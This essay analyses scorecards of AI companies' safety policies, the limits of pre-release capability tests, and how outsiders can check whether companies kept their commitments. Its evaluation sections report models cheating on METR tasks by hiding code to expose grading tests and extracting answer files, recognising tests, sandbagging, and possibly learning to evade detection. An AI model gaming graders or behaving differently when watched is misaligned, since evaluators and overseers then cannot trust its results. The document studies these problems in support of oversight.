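Meta's policy lists, for each risk domain, the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent". One of them is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. SaferAI gave this 75% on the criterion that a company should define its risk tolerance at least in words, the highest score of the twelve. Read as a promise, "must strive" is weak, but this criterion only requires a company to describe the outcomes it won't accept. The score then passes through four averages:

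| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tolerance defined? Three criteria, 33% each | 0.33 × (75 + 10 + 0) | 28% |
| Setting a tolerance: 80% definition, 20% the process for choosing it | 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 0 | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: 35% setting a tolerance, 65% putting it into practice | 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29 | 27% |
| Overall: four dimensions, 25% each | (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 | 21% |

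Meta's policy received the 10 in the first row for expressing hope that people will get better at quantifying risk. The original criterion is worth 2.3% of the total score (0.33 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25), so Meta's top-scoring answer contributed 1.7 of the company's 21 points.

SaferAI publishes every weight, so anyone can repeat these calculations and find an error. Naver's subtotal for its danger thresholds is 15%, but it is an average of 10, 0 and 0%, so it can't be above 10%. Ten of the twelve subtotals in that row, including Meta's, don't match their component scores. Correcting them would change any company's total by at most about half a point, and Meta's would still round to 21%. Outsiders might not notice much larger errors in a scorecard that published only final grades.

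### What the scores show

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
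| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best answer to every criterion from whichever policy had it. The four dimensions have equal weights, so the overall ceiling is the average of their ceilings, (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 = 53.75, or 54%. Averaging the top company's score in each dimension gives only (32 + 28 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 37.5%, because different companies have good answers even within a single dimension. In governance, for example, G42 has a risk committee of senior managers, OpenAI has a standing advisory group and Microsoft has internal audit.

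SaferAI argues that the ceiling, which is three times the median, shows what companies could achieve now. This is mostly convincing, since a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a rival has already made it. But 16 of the 65 top scores come from companies outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capability, and those companies may find it easy to promise things they don't expect to have to do. The ceiling is also somewhat too high because each score is a judgement call, and picking the best of twelve tends to select scores where the graders were generous.

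Three gaps appear in nearly every policy. One is in looking for previously unknown risks, where nine companies score 0% and the other three score no more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's policy promised a team to look for new kinds of risk, so at least one company once thought it could do this.

Risk tolerance is another gap, with every company scoring below 25%. A complete risk tolerance would state both a probability and a severity, such as a less than 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can check whether its safeguards are strong enough to meet its own standard.

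The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. Companies mostly describe research that they intend to do. SaferAI accepts that this may honestly reflect an unsolved problem, and it probably does, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether a company is ready.

Two companies revised their policies while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost marks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August xAI had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy defined one threshold as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", replaces three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and lets the company justify a release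 by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. SaferAI notes that a company can improve its practice while simplifying its document, but that readers can't tell whether this has happened unless the company explains its changes.

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and finished its assessment before version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anthropic scored 50% on the criterion about stopping development. If that fell to zero and nothing else changed, its total would drop by 1.6 points out of 100, just enough to put it behind OpenAI. The new reports and outside reviews in version 3.0 might offset some of that loss. The total gives little weight to the promise at the centre of the argument over Anthropic's policy, so the criterion score is more useful than the total to readers who care mainly about that promise.

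### A rubric without scores

An earlier, different design by GovAI researchers, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), grades policies from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") on each of seven criteria. Credibility (the evidence that the policy would keep risk acceptable) and robustness (how it allows for uncertainty) concern whether the policy would work if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check. The rubric has 21 indicators to help graders but no weights, which Alaga and colleagues list as a limitation. The paper contains only sample grades for unnamed policies.

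They suggest three ways of using the rubric. Outside researchers could fill it in as a survey or run a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, meet to discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. An auditor with access to confidential documents and staff could also do the grading, and only this method would give a good view of how the company behaves.

SaferAI objects that broad criteria like these leave open which practices would satisfy them, and expects that a policy with a high score on its own 65 criteria would also do well on the broader rubrics. That seems too hopeful, because credibility in the GovAI rubric doesn't depend on current best practice. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal policy might be to train no frontier models until someone can formally prove them safe, so a company at SaferAI's peer ceiling could still get a poor grade for credibility. A promise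 that is very hard to keep would also lose marks for feasibility in the GovAI rubric but gain them from SaferAI for being firm. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its policy plausibly became less credible and more feasible. The GovAI rubric would show these changes separately, while a single percentage would combine them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies as a whole. The July edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute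 averages the grades and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

The four indicators in the safety frameworks domain have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. The table compares the 2026 results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. Scores follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, Dec. 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Frameworks, Dec. 2025 |
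|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D | D+ |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | Not graded |

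Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI went from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, crossing the boundary at 2.3. The panel's judgement on existential safety is clear regardless of the exact boundaries. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+, while Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies got an F.

Anthropic's frameworks grade rose from C+ to B- in the period when the company removed its promise to pause. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports reviewers' complaints that such retreats have "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. Perhaps the reviewers valued Anthropic's new reports and its plans for outside audits more than they minded losing the promise. Changes to the panel, which two members left and one joined, may also have affected the grade. Because the individual grades are confidential,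 outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered.

The index also gives credit for things that matter to the institute in particular, such as answering its questionnaire and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Meta answered the questionnaire in 2026 but not in 2025, and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI did the reverse and fell from fourth to seventh. The questionnaire is one of 37 indicators and can't explain changes that large by itself, but a company that doesn't answer also leaves the reviewers with less evidence in its favour.

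### Why the same company can rank differently

SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, as did AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, which gave it 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI explains that it scores only written commitments, and that Meta's are more explicit about how disasters could happen and about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also count safety research and reports on individual models.

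The two scorecards measure different things, so which is more useful depends on the decision. SaferAI's will tell someone drafting a law about what policies must contain more than the index will, while the index is probably more informative for someone choosing an employer. The index also grades Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which SaferAI cannot score because they have published no policy.

But the difference in scope can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind also gets a higher grade than Meta in the institute's frameworks domain, C against C-. The two groups may have read different editions, as Meta published a fuller policy before the 2026 index. They also weight their criteria differently, and SaferAI's own ranking depends on its weights. If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, with the other 10 points spread evenly over the other dimensions, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by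 33% to 32%.

### How far to trust a score

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although it had committed to sharing such results. SaferAI cites this case as an example of how a company's conduct can differ from the score its policy document receives. It responds that it chose practices that companies ought to document in public, so a low score means that the policy, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of the low scores but not of the high ones. SaferAI agrees that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company from one that has only written a good policy.

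SaferAI also scores whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality. A company that announced it would accept a 5% chance each year of a million deaths would meet the criterion for a fully quantified risk tolerance. It would lose marks only for failing to justify departing so far from the norms of other industries, and that criterion is worth less than 1% of the total score.

Close rankings depend on how graders settle their disagreements. One step in the middle of SaferAI's scale is 25 points, so on a criterion worth 5% a single step moves the total by 1.25 points, more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI says that several researchers reviewed every score until little disagreement remained, and that readers can inspect the reasoning. But agreement among colleagues who share an ideal is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential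 Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six AI governance arrangements alone and warns that others might rate borderline cases differently. Rost points to V-Dem, a project that has many experts rate countries' political systems and measures how far they disagree. Neither SaferAI nor the institute publishes a measure like that. A range beside each score would show which differences between companies are larger than the disagreement among graders.

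SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses in a footnote, because it helped write the policy of G42, the company in third place. Readers may want to discount that ranking, but the study's main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Leaving G42 out lowers the peer ceiling only from 54% to about 52%.

It is harder to say whether nuclear power and aviation are the right comparison. Those industries built up their standards over decades of accidents, and SaferAI says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It calls its benchmark aspirational, and defends it by arguing that the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. Some experts want that level of assurance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, has asked companies to show that the yearly risk of losing control is one in a hundred million, which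 he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors.

The comparison works better for some dimensions than for others. A risk committee or an internal auditor can do much the same job at an AI company as at a bank. The median score for governance is 20% and the ceiling is 75%, and SaferAI suggests that this gap exists because companies haven't adopted existing methods. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it. Low marks for governance are therefore a fairer criticism of a company than low marks for risk analysis. The borrowed standard may be too easy in one respect, because an AI model, unlike a valve, might behave differently when it is being inspected.

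Companies can also raise their scores by changing what they write without changing what they do. SaferAI tells each company what to add, which helps those that only want a better score as much as those that want to improve. OpenAI scores 0% for a risk committee of managers and 0% for internal audit. Two paragraphs that scored 90% each would add about 3.7 points to its total and put it ahead of Anthropic, however little the committee and the auditors then did. SaferAI recognises the danger and hopes that enforcement will help, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. Fines discourage empty promises, but they also give companies a reason to make vague ones, which are hard to break. SaferAI's scores reward specific promises, but a large developer will often give more weight to a lawyer's advice to write "may" than to a few points on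 a scorecard.

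## Testing whether a policy's safety evaluations can support its decisions

A policy can score well on every criterion about thresholds and still fail, because the company's tests may miss the ability that should have triggered its promise. An if-then commitment protects people only if the company finds out that the "if" has come true before the ability does any harm. For that, five assumptions have to hold:

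- the tests cover the threats that matter, and a model that fails them really can't do the dangerous thing;
- elicitation brings out the model's full ability;
- the model doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it;
- the company can forecast how far ability will grow before the next test;
- safeguards are ready by the time the company needs them.

Anyone reviewing a company's risk report can note the evidence the company offers for each item on this list, and will usually find none for some items.

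### MIRI's argument that tests cannot rule a danger out

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) begins with the procedure that companies follow. A company works out how a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the if-then commitment applies; otherwise, the company concludes that the model is probably safe.

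That conclusion follows only if every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task. A model that could cause the same harm in another way would fail the proxy task and still be dangerous.

For models that don't exist yet, companies look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This also assumes that the precursors do come first, that the gap is long enough for a test to fall inside it, and that the company tracks everything that raises ability, including better algorithms and data as well as computing power. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. But they know of no general method for working out which abilities come first.

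In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can give a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. Their best example involves buffer overflows, a common programming error that attackers exploit. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them on one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around it), it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A company with a 50% threshold would have judged the model to be below it on the first result and above it on the second.

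The argument is weaker for misuse than for loss of control. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. A company can arrange this by giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them train it further, though they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. A misaligned model could act without a human attacker, so to rule out loss of control, evaluators have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and nobody knows how to tell when they have.

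Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, and have outside experts review them. Development would halt if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. They say nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for autonomous systems, so a regulator who adopted the whole proposal today would probably have to stop frontier development. MIRI wants frontier development stopped anyway, and has also raised its doubts about testing with the US government. A regulator who doesn't want to stop development could still adopt the disclosure requirements. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes something similar to those requirements, a "Validity Case" in which a provider supports its claim, limits reliance on it to what the evidence supports,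 and lets others challenge and correct it.

### How evaluators reply

Evaluators mostly don't claim an upper bound. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement because the estimate was on trend, METR knew of no risky change in how OpenAI had built or trained the model, and it had already judged the previous model unlikely to pose serious risks through automated research or by spreading on its own. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence of safety by itself, but much stronger evidence when the model closely resembles a predecessor that people have used for months. This reasoning no longer works when a model departs from the trend, which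 is when a scaling policy matters most.

A decision also requires a probability, though Barnett and Thiergart sometimes write as if it required proof. If several skilled teams with full access each spend a month on a model and fail, a lone amateur with ordinary access is unlikely to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, but reply that real evaluations fall far short of such an effort.

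METR has since moved somewhat closer to MIRI's view of tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set a goal of assessing loss-of-control risk across the whole industry. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks developers for evidence on their internal incidents, on whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. None of these is a pre-release test of a single model. METR and MIRI now agree that such tests are not enough to assess loss-of-control risk, but MIRI concludes that development should stop, while METR is trying to collect the missing evidence.

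### A biology trial with an uncertain answer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent check on whether safety tests measure the right danger. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group each participant was in judged the results.

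Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These models score very well on written tests of biological knowledge, sometimes better than experts, so those scores seem to have overstated how much the models would help a beginner in the lab. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

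The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

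Suppose a company must decide whether this counts as "significantly" helping a novice, which it defines as a doubling. The interval runs from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling. A company that wanted to release its model could truthfully report no significant difference, although a critic could point out that the trial didn't exclude a doubling.

Elicitation was also weak. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. That is realistic for beginners, but a regulator can learn little from it about a determined group with better tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. The trial was also slow. It ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, after the companies had released newer models. A company that waited for evidence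 of this quality before each release would always have results for an older model.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use for grading. On another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

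| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is roughly a year and a half of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

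Counting cheating as failure makes sense when a test measures how much honest work a model can do, but less so when it measures danger, because a model that breaks into the grading system has shown an ability that a safety policy should address. A company that reports only the standard figure should say how many attempts it marked as failures for cheating.

METR still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The judgement is probably right, but the test designed to measure autonomous ability contributed little to it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information, and METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

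Part of the difficulty is a shortage of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, of which METR counted only 31 that take a person eight hours or longer. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can't tell where a model's ability ends unless the model fails some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR published newer results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

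That result fits the opposite criticism, that time horizons make models look more capable than they are. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all and none involves working with anyone else. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. If so, even the lower bound holds only for the kind of task the evaluators set. Overestimating capability is the safer mistake for a scaling policy, but after several false alarms, a company will find it harder to get anyone to act on a real one.

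### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported an attempt to train such behaviour out of OpenAI's models. Covert misbehaviour fell sharply, but the trained models also remarked more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found that a model misbehaved less when it believed this, so some of the improvement may disappear when models don't believe they are being tested.

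Counting how often a model says it is being tested is no longer enough to show how often it recognises a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell an evaluation from real use even when it doesn't say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this isn't distorting the results much yet, and predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and mention it less.

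The news site Forkast reports that when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, the model tried to work out what Apollo wanted and was completely wrong in around 70% of samples. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that adjusts its behaviour to the wrong test still gives evaluators a result they can't interpret.

One remedy is to train the model further on the task being tested, so that its results reflect what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of good performance, such as known security flaws. It can't work for abilities beyond those of people, because nobody can supply the examples.

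GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then need to find out why the bad behaviour stopped. Otherwise the argument is open to the objection that it can't be falsified, since it treats bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as worrying. A clean record would be very weak evidence of safety if the company had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, and stronger evidence if it had not. METR points out that outsiders can't establish this by testing a finished model and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

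### How far apart tests can be

Even a perfect test describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. Companies therefore leave a safety buffer by setting the threshold below the level they think is dangerous. The size of the buffer they need depends on how often they test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company worries about models with a time horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months, which is 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. In the worst case, a model tests just below the threshold and is not tested again until the next scheduled date. The threshold can therefore be no higher than 40 ÷ 1.7, or about 24 hours, with tests every three months, and 40 ÷ 2.8, or about 14 hours, with tests every six.

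Those figures assume that safeguards appear on the day of the test. If they take another two months to build, the company has to allow for five or eight months of growth. The estimate may also be too low. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the interval under METR's standard method was about 3.5 times the central estimate (40 ÷ 11.3), and a cautious company would divide by that as well:

| What the threshold allows for | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
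|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| The same, plus two months to prepare safeguards | 17 hours | 10 hours |
| The same, plus a measurement error of 3.5 times | 4.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

The last two allowances lower the threshold by more than switching from six-monthly to three-monthly tests raises it. With tests every six months, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only a few minutes short of the final threshold in November 2025. A company on that schedule would have needed to start work on its safeguards about a year ago to be ready for a 40-hour model.

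The growth rate is itself uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as one doubling every seven months. A company that relied on it would have expected 1.8-fold growth in six months, whereas the newer rate gives 2.8-fold. If the doubling time fell to two months, growth in six months would be eightfold. Progress may already be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is for a general index of benchmarks, so it doesn't convert directly into a doubling time for task length.

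The example omits several complications. The most important is that the 40-hour figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one or whether one exists. A time horizon describes software tasks at a 50% success rate, so it is barely relevant to biology, and an attacker who can try a hundred times may accept a 5% success rate. Ability also increases in steps with each new model, and can jump without new training, as GPT-4 Turbo's did when its scaffolding improved. Companies can account for some of these problems by testing whenever training computation or elicitation methods change substantially, as well as at regular intervals. No testing schedule helps if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, or if a misaligned model causes harm inside the company during training.

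### Treating a threshold as reached

Companies have partly answered MIRI by no longer trying to prove that a model is below the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses similar language, "treating" all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not with new ones. Under this approach an unclear test result leads to more protection, so the company no longer gains by testing half-heartedly.

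Assuming that a threshold has been crossed when the evidence is uncertain works best when the safeguards already exist and the company can afford them. Otherwise, the company tends to resolve doubt in its own favour. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the whole job of a junior researcher. The model had passed most of the autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show the limit of its ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead. With biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic had treated uncertainty as a reason to assume that the threshold was crossed.

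The threshold that remains, for AI progress at double the normal rate, has the same problem. METR's estimate from inside Anthropic was about double, but its range ran from well below that to well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the same a few days later in its filing to the securities regulator. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Tests of public models alone would have missed part of the change.

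A team commenting on a scaling policy could ask for one extra sentence stating whether the upper end of an estimate's interval or its central value determines if a threshold has been crossed. If the upper end of a credible estimate counts, the biology trial and METR's estimate for Anthropic would both cross a threshold set at a doubling. If only the central value counts, the biology result falls short and METR's estimate is too close to the threshold to tell. If the policy doesn't specify which counts, the company can choose after it has seen the result.

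## Checking whether a company kept its commitments

An outside checker starts with the list of a company's firm duties, including the trigger, deadline and exceptions for each, and sets aside those that have not yet fallen due. This is easy when a duty has a date, but for a conditional duty the checker has to find out whether the trigger occurred, and often only the company knows.

The next step is to gather the public record, mainly system cards (the documents on testing and safeguards that companies publish with new models), risk reports, incident reports and legal filings. Companies edit their web pages, so the checker should save dated copies. The checker also needs the version of the policy in force when the company made the commitment and the version in force when the commitment fell due.

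Nathan Calvin of Encode objects, in the list of complaints that thezvi reproduces, that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, which is separate from its scaling policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a regulator who read only that framework could find Anthropic fully compliant even if it had broken a promise in its scaling policy about models it uses internally.

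Each duty then goes into one of four classes:

a) kept, if the record shows that the company did what it promised in time;

b) broken, if the record shows that it didn't;

c) changed before it fell due, if the company rewrote or dropped the promise first;

d) impossible to check from outside.

A lack of public evidence means different things for different duties. If a company promised a report by a certain date and no report exists, it broke the promise. If it promised to monitor its AI agents and has published nothing about this, it may still be monitoring them very well, so the duty belongs in (d). The checker should send the company a draft before publishing, because a single internal document can show whether it kept a commitment. The final result should give the number of duties in each class rather than a single compliance rate, which would reward vague promises because nobody can show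 that a company broke them.

Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is easy to check. Counting from 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect, the next report was due by 24 August. A post on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), records that Anthropic published a 186-page report on 14 August, so it met the deadline.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

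In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

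OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI had written in the model's system card that the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and OpenAI's experts agreed. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

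Calvin read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The right class depends on how the commitment is read. If High cyber capability alone triggers the duty, OpenAI appears to have broken it. If the trigger also includes autonomy, outsiders can't tell whether the duty ever applied, because that depends on internal judgements about something OpenAI can't yet measure. A checker should probably hold a company to the meaning an ordinary reader would have taken from the text before the release. Otherwise a company could write an ambiguous promise and later choose whichever meaning suits it. This standard would justify criticising OpenAI, though a court might accept the company's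 reading. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### A security standard that changed eight days early

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the level 3 security standard through the footnote that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Eight days later, on 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under level 3 protections. Anthropic still promised to protect model weights well against attackers who don't work for a state.

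This belongs in class (c). A checker who looked only at the version in force on 22 May would miss the change and might well mark the promise as kept.

In the same document, Anthropic defends revisions in general by saying it can't anticipate which security measures will suit models far beyond the current frontier, so it expects to keep adjusting them. That is a good reason to leave the rules for distant models open, but a weaker one for changing a rule about a model that is nearly ready. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not put level 3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. It could have kept the old standard, admitted any shortfall on insiders and relied on that provision. The public record doesn't show whether there was a shortfall, so we can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it would have failed to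 meet it.

### What inside access adds

Some lapses leave no public trace until the company reports them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote that it had not noticed the gap earlier, and that the discovery led it to take a worse view of its past protection against known chemical and biological weapons. An outside checker that spring would have had to put the duty in class (d), though a careless one would have put it in (a). The table of contents of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

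A reviewer inside the company can read the logs, test the software and interview the people who run it. That could move many duties out of class (d), provided the reviewer looks in the right place; Anthropic's own staff missed the gap despite having complete access.

### GovAI's design for a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could invite an outside body to check whether it follows its own safety policy. It distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which tests whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it perfectly. A company could therefore pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

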